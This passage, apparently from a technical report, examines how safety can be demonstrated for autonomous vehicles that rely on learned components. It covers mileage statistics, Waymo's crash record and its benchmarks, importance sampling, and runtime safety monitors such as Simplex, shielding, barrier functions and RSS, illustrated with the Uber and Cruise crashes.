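e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

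If a car drives for 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than three times per 1,000 hours on average. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the test has not shown that.

Koopman and Wagner imagined a million cars that each drive for an hour a day, with a target of one catastrophic failure in the fleet every thousand days. That is one failure per billion hours, similar to the limits for aircraft. Demonstrating that rate takes about three billion failure-free hours under the rule of three. A fleet of 3,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's at the end of 2025, would have to drive day and night for 114 years to reach that total.

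Matching human drivers is a less demanding target. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles:

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. That distance falls as the fatality rate of human drivers rises. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that this rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, about 214 million miles would be enough.

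A car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and the chance of at least one is 78%. After one death, the total distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

### How learned systems strain the formula

The formula assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Suppose one test mile in 10,000 has standing water on the road. Then 275 million test miles without a fatal crash include only 27,500 miles with standing water, and by the rule of three, the fatal crash rate in those conditions could be as high as one per 9,000 miles. If the company expands to a city where one mile in a hundred has standing water, the test results can't rule out a death rate a hundred times the human one, though nobody would expect it to be that high.

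The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful when every car runs the same weights. A low winter sun that blinds one car's detector may blind hundreds of others across the city that morning. Failures then come in clusters, so a million miles on similar streets in similar weather provide less information than the formula implies.

Finally, the formula assumes that p stays the same, but developers of learned systems may release new software every few weeks. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets a new version every six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles show only that the version's death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit about eleven times the human rate.

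### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo has by far the largest public record. On its Safety Impact page, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts its crashes regardless of fault and compares them with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By this measure, it had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

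| Type of crash with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of them, since a car that drives carefully can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

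The 95% figure rests on very few events. It works out at three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. By the standard Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. The true reduction is therefore plausibly between 85% and 99%, which is large at either end.

Waymo researchers have developed this comparison in a series of journal papers. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. By 56.7 million miles, they had enough data to separate eleven crash types, and Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*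 (2026) reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. When the comparison included only drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles alone do not explain Waymo's advantage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often.

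The IIHS estimates become much less certain when the data are split into smaller groups. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the estimate was based on two crashes. For cyclists, the estimate was based on three crashes and was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

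### Disputes about the human benchmark

Much depends on the human rate in the comparison. The two sources use these rates for crashes with injuries, per million miles:

| City | Human rate used by Waymo | Human rate used by IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

Waymo adds the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That explains almost all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it would raise the IIHS rate for San Francisco only to 1.87 injury crashes per million miles. Geography probably accounts for most of the rest. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area. Against a rate of 1.87, Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco would be a 64% reduction instead of 90%. Waymo's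 approach is fairer if its cars do drive mostly on the more dangerous streets. Its cars have fewer injury crashes than either benchmark, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

Empty cars also lower the injury count. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample had nobody inside, and that crashes of empty cars were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo replies that its crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as its crashes that injured someone, and airbags deploy even in an empty car.

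All these comparisons rely on mileage figures supplied by Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage, because it compares only the mix of crash types, across every company that files reports. It therefore can't show whether driverless cars crash less, but its results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen especially far.

Another objection is that the record covers only some driving conditions. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The published rates exclude freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The results also describe a whole service, including remote staff who advise the cars, so nobody can attribute them to the neural networks alone. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said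 the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Injuries and deaths

The evidence on injuries is strong. Researchers using crash reports, insurance claims and police-reportable incidents all found large reductions, and the possible biases are too small to reverse that finding.

Waymo states that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. The IIHS data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is above the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle involved. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one such crash in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, and would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo's having none is therefore weak evidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

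Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, and its public summary does not separate the two. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. The upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate, if none of the three crashes was fatal, and 2.9, above the human rate, if all of them were.

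A single event can therefore change the conclusion, whoever caused it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the period these data cover, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane. Waymo's method counts any crash in which its car was touched, so a death like this would count as much as one its software had caused.

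### Old miles and new software

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too little data for each release and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' systems to measure the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the service's record so far, but it gives poor evidence of whether the current release is safe.

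If a new release made serious crashes ten times as frequent and drove 24 million miles before anyone noticed, it would have about 2.7 such crashes. The pooled record would go from three crashes in 271 million miles to 5.7 in 295 million, a rate still 91% below the human one.

Some harms are frequent enough that a release's own mileage can provide the evidence. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would show that the release is no worse than human drivers. In 2026 Waymo reported driving over four million miles a week, and at that pace the test would take less than four weeks. The same test for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles, or eight months. With a new version every six weeks, most of the evidence about deaths has to come from older software.

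The case for carrying over earlier test evidence is strongest when the change to the system cannot affect the behaviour that was tested. If the team changes only the passengers' screen and leaves the detector as it was, the earlier test miles still count in full. This requires separate components with well-defined interfaces, which an end-to-end network does not have.

After retraining the system, the team can replay recorded drives through the old and new versions. Wherever the new version makes the same decisions, the outcome of the original drive is still good evidence. If the versions differ on one mile in 10,000, then the team has 20,000 of 200 million recorded miles left to examine. The recordings can't show what would have happened on those miles, because the other road users in them don't react to the new decisions. The team has to simulate those miles or drive them again.

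Insurers have a method for evidence that is only partly relevant. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies it to driverless cars that move into new operating conditions. In a simple version for software releases, each old mile counts as a fraction w of a new one:

effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

With 24 million new miles and 200 million old ones weighted at w = 0.5, the total is 124 million. If none of the miles involved a death, the upper bound is 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 12.5 from the new miles alone. But the team has to justify the 0.5 with evidence other than the mileage, because the weight depends on how much the software changed and how well the team tested it.

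Waymo argues instead that good results on the road build confidence in its process for approving releases. That is reasonable, but the sample then consists of releases instead of miles. Twenty good releases in a row would still be consistent with a 14% chance that the next one is bad. Reducing that to 1% would take about 300 good releases in a row, or 35 years at one every six weeks. Waymo has already had at least one bad release, in August 2025, after which its cars illegally passed school buses.

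### Scenario catalogues and the search for failures

Road testing is an inefficient way to look for rare failures because most miles are uneventful. With a scenario catalogue, a team can test difficult situations directly and repeat them for every release.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes such a test, which Liu, Wang and colleagues built from 14 driving skills at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles. For one skill, responding to a car that cuts in, they took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public data set and described each by the gap and the difference in speed. They then calculated how hard the following car would have to brake, compared this with how hard people brake in practice, and sampled more heavily from the dangerous cases. They left out cases that were trivial or that no driver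 could have handled.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove each case three times in simulation, and a single collision meant failing the skill. It passed six of the 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 79% of cases.

A catalogue works well for a cut-in with two variables, because 20 values for each give only 400 combinations to simulate. A scene with ten such variables, including the pedestrian's speed, the light and the position of a parked van, has about 10 trillion. Testers therefore use adaptive search, in which a program runs a few cases, selects those that came closest to a collision, and tries variations on them. Adaptive search can take thousands of runs to find a failure that random testing might miss in millions. However, the share of runs that end in a crash can't be used as a crash rate, because the search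 favours cases likely to cause one.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that in real traffic another driver runs a red light in front of the car at one crossing in 100,000. The tester raises this to one in ten. Each resulting crash then counts not as one crash but as

(1/100,000) / (1/10) = 1/10,000 of a crash

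If 10,000 simulated crossings produce 50 crashes, the estimated real rate is 50 × 1/10,000 / 10,000, or one crash per two million crossings. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million crossings to produce 50 crashes, so the method is 10,000 times faster.

Real traffic has many kinds of danger, so the Michigan team used reinforcement learning to teach simulated drivers when to drive dangerously. According to Mcity, the training method discards the long stretches of responsible driving and keeps the moments when a driver has to act. The team tested a real automated vehicle on tracks with simulated traffic around it, and the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than it would have in ordinary traffic.

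Liu and colleagues ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity with this kind of traffic. They estimated one crash per 332 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that no fixed scenario had targeted. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware replanned its path and then stayed stuck. Its developers fixed this after the team reported it.

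To check the simulation against reality, the team ran it with simulated human drivers and no automated car. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data, and the mix of crash types was also close. This is a better check than most simulators get. It shows that the simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones when they drive among themselves, but it did not test whether they respond to an automated car as real people would. The team also had no real crash rate for Autoware to compare with its estimate.

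Two other limits matter for a safety case. First, the team gave Autoware the true positions of all objects instead of camera images, so its one crash per 332 miles includes no crashes from missed detections. Testing the emergency brake this way would leave out the component most in doubt. Second, Autoware crashes so often that ordinary simulation would have revealed the problem within a few thousand miles. The speed-up matters most for a car as good as a human driver, which crashes about once every 333,000 miles, and for such a car even a small error in the simulated traffic could dominate the result.

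The correction also depends on knowing how often each event really happens. If drivers run the red light three times as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. If nobody put an event into the simulator, the estimate leaves out any crashes it would cause, however many laps the car completes.

### Finding 3-7 and the unknown part of the test

According to Finding 3-7 of the National Academies, some of the assumptions behind test results cannot be checked before deployment. This applies above all to novelty detectors. Engineers test a novelty detector by keeping some kinds of object out of training and counting how many of those objects it flags. They can also plot how its accuracy improves as they train on more kinds, and extrapolate.

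Suppose developers leave cargo bikes, mobility scooters and horse-drawn carriages out of the training data, and the detector flags 98% of them as unfamiliar. This result predicts how well it will detect other new objects only if these three types are representative of the ones it will encounter. A delivery robot that looks much like a litter bin may differ from familiar objects in a way that none of the three does. Testing on more images of carriages would reduce the statistical error but would not show whether the three types are representative.

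The same finding applies to the detector that decides whether the car is still inside its operational design domain. Testing the detector relies on the assumption that the team has collected examples of all the important ways the car can leave that domain. The National Academies consider this assumption easier to support, because independent teams can list those ways separately and compare their lists.

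### Operating record or process compliance

Some people conclude that regulators should judge a driverless car mainly by its record. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that the technology should be judged on consistent data over millions of miles, not on "a single viral video". A record measures harm directly. It reflects faults in the training data, the reward and the requirements, and nobody has to inspect the network's weights. Compliance with a process is indirect evidence, and even in aviation people know little about how much of the safety record is due to the standards.

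Someone has to drive the first hundred million miles before there is enough data to show whether the cars are safe. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Each crash was enough to end the company's programme, and neither company had driven far enough to detect the danger statistically beforehand. Waymo cites RAND research suggesting that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That may well be right, but it assumes that the cars are already safer, and a new company has no driving record to prove it. Most companies can't currently be judged on their records anyway, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate.

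Waymo does not rely on its driving record to approve its software. It describes the figures as validation after deployment, and uses its safety case and acceptance criteria to decide whether a release is safe enough. This division seems right. The record of 271 million miles is better evidence about injuries on the kinds of street where Waymo has already driven than any audit of its procedures. But the decision about a new city, a new release or a new company has to be made before those miles have been driven, so it rests on process, simulation and design.

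Mileage is weakest as evidence about catastrophes that affect many cars at once, such as a corrupted map update or a hidden trigger in a shared network. The whole fleet is exposed to such a fault together, so a year of operation counts as one year of testing, whether the fleet has ten cars or 3,000. After three years without such an event, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of one per year.

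## Can a simpler verified component keep a learned one safe?

A company that can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles of evidence can design the vehicle so that its safety depends less on the learned component. In 2016 Koopman and Wagner recommended such a design, the monitor/actuator pair. A complex component, the actuator, drives the vehicle, and a much simpler one, the monitor, checks its actions against a few safety rules. If an action breaks a rule, the monitor overrides it or shuts the function down. After their workshops with Swedish carmakers, Borg and colleagues recommended a similar idea, the "safety cage", in *Safely Entering the Deep*.

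### The V-model for the safety rules alone

In the reinforcement learning version of the emergency brake, a trained policy chooses how hard to brake. The team can put the old two-line function, `must_brake`, back into the car as a monitor. Whenever the function returns true, the car brakes fully, whatever the policy chose. Otherwise, the car follows the policy's command.

The monitor has everything the V-model needs. Its requirement is a formula, a second person can review the code, three unit tests achieve MC/DC, and a trace link connects the braking rate to the 12. The team develops the monitor to the integrity level the hazard requires. The policy has other requirements, such as smooth braking and reasonable progress. Violating these annoys passengers but doesn't injure them, so ordinary testing is enough. The team can retrain the policy every month because the evidence for the monitor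 doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

This works only for hazards the monitor covers. `must_brake` can only add braking, so it doesn't prevent the team's other hazard, unnecessary hard braking. The policy could still brake fully on an empty road. A second rule could limit braking when nothing is in the way, but the two rules would conflict whenever the detector was unsure about an object. Each added rule also makes the monitor more complex.

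### The Simplex architecture

Engineers devised the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to controllers built on large pretrained models, and stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one does. The safe controller may only be able to stop the vehicle, which is why engineers can hope to verify it.

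The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this with a pendulum that a motor balances upright. They calculated a region of angles and speeds from which the safe controller should be able to bring the pendulum back, and an index that rises from 0 at the balance point to 1 at the region's edge. The monitor takes control away from a neural network when the index reaches 1 and returns it when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. A guarantee would also require the monitor to predict the effect of each command, because one bad command could push the pendulum out of the region before the monitor reacts. The researchers left out this prediction because that never happened in their experiments, but a safety assessor would probably want it included.

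They also tested a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor reduces the lidar data to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. As obstacles get closer, it caps the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s, and then stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within its 100-millisecond cycle.

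In the traditional form of Simplex, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That paper's version can return control to the network and retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe command. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the safe controller with checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally produced unsafe commands. The proof therefore depends on the checks correctly predicting how the aircraft will move.

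### Shielding

A shield overrides any action of a learned policy that it can't prove safe. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x with speed v, can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B, and receives a new command at least every T seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if

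x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after it accelerates for a full cycle, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. An engineer can use a proof assistant to prove that a train obeying this rule never passes e. The proof holds for any learned driver because the rule doesn't depend on how the driver makes decisions.

The proof depends on the brakes achieving B, but setting B very low to be safe makes the train overcautious. Feng and colleagues therefore designed shields that start cautiously and relax as measurements during operation reduce the uncertainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the best estimates of the environment's behaviour from data as exact. A shield built this way has no guarantee and can permit unsafe actions.

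Developers can also use a shield during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds. In one, an agent earns a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for slipping into lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and slipped only a few times. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training. In another, an adversary chases the agent, and the unshielded agent never learned to escape effectively. A shield can therefore improve performance as well as safety, at least in simple environments whose rules the developers know.

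### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses safety as a margin h, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle minus a required minimum, which must not fall below 0. A filter then picks the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now)

where λ is the share of the margin that the vehicle may use up in one step. The vehicle can approach an obstacle quickly from far away but has to slow down as the margin shrinks. The filter often needs to change a command only slightly, where a simple shield would replace it with full braking.

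*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) explains why this condition can fail when braking power is limited. Suppose λ is 0.2, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and a car approaches a stationary one at 15 m/s. The car covers 1.5 m per step, so the condition allows full speed until 20% of the margin is less than 1.5 m, which happens at 7.5 m. But a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop from that speed, so no command can prevent the crash by the time the filter first requires braking.

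Their own filter calculates the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle braked to a stop, and applies the condition to that margin. In the example, stopping uses up 18.75 m, so the filter starts to slow the car at a margin of about 26 m. Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, with learned policies that had collided more than twice per kilometre during training. It prevented every collision, including on maps the policies had not trained on. In a simulation based on the recorded traffic of 1,264 vehicles, filtered policies that had been trained further had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

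The guarantee assumes that all the vehicles cooperate and share their exact positions, speeds and routes without delay. A car in ordinary traffic has to estimate these from its sensors.

Calculating exactly which states are safe takes too much computing for complicated vehicles, so some researchers train a neural network to approximate the safe states. In *ConDR* (2026), simulated aircraft and other vehicles collided in up to 26.5% of runs without a filter, and the best learned filters sometimes reduced the collision rate to zero. But unless someone can verify the finished filter, a learned filter brings back the review and traceability problems that the monitor was supposed to avoid.

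### A following distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. As *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out, the rear car is responsible for keeping enough distance to avoid hitting the car in front. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the minimum distance as

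d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

with 0 as the minimum if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's maximum acceleration is a, b_r is the braking rate it can be relied on to achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, explains that the rear car may do anything during its response time, so the formula assumes the worst case, which is that it accelerates as hard as it can.

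Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s. The rear car responds within half a second, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

d = 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 16²/12 − 15²/16 = 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 − 14.06 ≈ 15.0 m

A monitor would force the car to brake whenever the gap fell below 15.0 m. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Required distance |
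|---|---|
| None | 15.0 m |
| The response takes one second | 26.0 m |
| The rear car's brakes achieve only 4 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| The front car is stationary | 29.1 m |
| The sensors report 17 m/s for the front car instead of 15 m/s | 11.0 m |

With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula gives 26.25 m, the emergency brake's stopping distance.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proved that two cars that follow these rules avoid a collision, whether they travel in the same direction or approach each other. As with the train, the proof covers every possible learned policy but relies on the chosen limits. If the front car hits a wall and stops almost at once, the rear car needs about 29 m and has only 15 m. RSS aims to ensure that a car doesn't cause an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one. A larger b_f would allow for more extreme events, but it would also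 lengthen every gap on the road. Someone has to judge how much of that risk is acceptable, because this can't be proved.

### Collisions and lost speed on model race cars

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compared three controllers with and without Simplex on simulated one-tenth-scale race cars. Twenty times a second, the monitor calculated everywhere the car could be during the next second if it held its current command. If this region overlapped a wall, an obstacle or the possible positions of another car, a safety controller took over and drove at no more than 0.3 m/s. The main controller regained control only after it had behaved safely for 1.5 seconds. The researchers ran each controller for a minute at a time, 60 times with Simplex and 60 times without, varying the speed, obstacles and number of cars.

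| Controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Program that follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Program that steers into the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex removed about 70% of the network's collisions and all of the path follower's. It made the gap-steering program worse overall because of one setting, where the target speed was 0.5 m/s and there were fewer cars. The program had no collisions there on its own, but collided in all ten runs with Simplex. The other cars also drove at 0.5 m/s, so one may have caught up with the car while the slower safety controller was driving it, although this didn't happen with more cars on the track.

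The cost in speed was high. With obstacles, the smaller number of cars and a target of 1.5 m/s, the monitor labelled only 28% of actions safe. If the network drove 28% of the time at full speed and the safety controller drove the rest at 0.3 m/s, the average would be

0.28 × 1.5 + 0.72 × 0.3 ≈ 0.64 m/s

which is less than half the target, and four of the five runs in that setting still ended in a collision. The researchers eliminated the remaining collisions by looking further ahead, but the safety controller then had to drive much more often. They had not verified the safety controller, so the experiment shows what a plausible but unproved fallback can do. An assessor should read the 12 collisions as a warning against calling a design safe because it has a monitor.

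More recent filters interfere less. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) simulated 100 intersection crossings each for three, four and five vehicles. Without the filter, 4, 12 and 15 crossings respectively ended in collisions. None did with the filter, though it also intervened in some crossings that would have been safe. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a network that estimates how much intervention each choice would require later, which roughly halved the average intervention in 100 collision-avoidance tests. The barrier conditions still apply, so an error in the learned estimate reduces efficiency but not safety.

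A filter with a short look-ahead is less dependable. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) added one to a learned driving policy. In ordinary tests it made almost no difference. When the car started up to 4.2 m off its path, the filter intervened often but didn't always keep the car inside its corridor. The paper therefore presents the filter as a practical aid rather than a safety certificate.

### When the monitor depends on the same perception

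All these rules take positions and speeds as inputs. In the emergency brake, `must_brake` gets its distance and yes-or-no inputs from the same learned detector that the policy uses. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor lets the car drive on, as its specification requires. The team has restored the V-model for the braking decision, but not for the detector output it depends on.

The monitor can use a different sensor. The rover's monitor used lidar rather than the camera, because lidar measures distance directly and simple code can process the result. But the neural network steered by the same lidar distances, so a lidar fault would affect both. A street would also be harder to monitor than a corridor, because the monitor would have to distinguish a pedestrian from a drifting plastic bag, or the vehicle would brake hard more often.

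Păsăreanu and colleagues found a way to build a monitor that sees only the network's estimates and doesn't assume they are correct. In their taxiway example, the aircraft starts on the centre line. Since the monitor has a model of how each steering command moves the aircraft, it can reject any sequence of estimates that might lead the aircraft off the taxiway. The simplest version has only seven states. However, the monitor has to reject many sequences that would have been harmless. Over long runs, the chance that it steps in at some point approaches 100%, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The method also needs a known starting position and an accurate model of the aircraft. It would be hard to apply to pedestrians, because a car's commands don't determine where they walk.

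### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. The software's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

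The car was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s) and would have needed about 42 m to stop, based on the emergency brake's figures. The software did not place her even partly in the car's path until about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 30 m away. A perfectly verified `must_brake` that relied on this software would have started braking too late to prevent the collision.

The car did have an independent system, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results support the case for a monitor with separate sensors and software.

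Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It relied on the operator to take over, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of operators. People monitor poorly when they have little to do for hours, and Uber had removed much of the automatic protection that could have made up for this.

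### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector could also alert the monitor. It typically compares the features a network calculates for a new object with those of known types, and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

The National Academies conclude that such detectors are never perfect, because neural networks learn only the features that their training task requires. For example, a network trained to tell pedestrians from cars might learn to do it by width alone. It would then represent a post as wide as a person the same way it represents a person, so the detector wouldn't flag the post. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the network has already discarded the differences between the two. More varied training data makes this failure less likely but can't rule it out.

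A stricter threshold also causes more false alarms. A detector that checks 20 images a second processes 72,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 72 false alarms an hour. A car that stopped each time would be useless and could cause rear-end collisions.

The same trade-off applies to a detector that checks whether the car is still inside its operational design domain. Satellite positioning can show that the car is on a permitted road, but the car may need a learned vision component to recognise fog, and that component makes mistakes too.

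The National Academies recommend a more gradual response to uncertainty than stopping. If a car can't identify an object 100 m ahead, it should slow down, which also gives its sensors a better view as it gets closer. In Tempe, the car kept changing its classification of Herzberg, which was a sign of uncertainty. If it had begun to brake at only 3 m/s² when it first detected her, it could have stopped about 45 m short of her.

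### Fail-operational design

A monitor that shuts down a faulty function is enough only if the vehicle is safe without that function. When a driver-assistance feature switches off, an attentive driver can take over, but a driverless car still has to steer and brake. Braking from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 m, and the road may bend in that distance. The car may also stop somewhere dangerous, such as a freeway lane, a tunnel or a railway crossing.

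Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman who had been thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled its software because it could make a car pull over after a crash when the car should have stayed where it was.

A fail-operational system keeps a limited service going after a failure. It needs a second channel with its own power, computer and sensors, and the ability to control the steering and brakes. Koopman and Wagner pointed out that this channel's task can be short and simple, such as getting the car to the side of the road. Suppose the main system and the backup each fail once in 1,000 hours, independently of each other, and pulling over takes a minute. The chance that the backup fails during that minute is 1 in 60,000, so both would fail together about once in

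1,000 × 60,000 = 60 million hours

The calculation assumes that the backup was working when the main system failed. A backup that broke unnoticed offers no protection, so the car has to test it regularly. The main system and the backup also must not fail from the same cause, such as a flaw in a pretrained network they share or low sun that blinds both their cameras.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

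An aircraft can't stop in the air, so anyone testing a learned pilot needs a fallback that can fly. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In December 2022, DARPA, the US defence research agency, began using it to fly agents trained by reinforcement learning. In September 2023, the agents flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

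The aircraft's flight software can disconnect an experimental controller that exceeds set limits and return the aircraft to its ordinary controls. The agents also had to follow training rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that the pilots never needed to during the dogfights.

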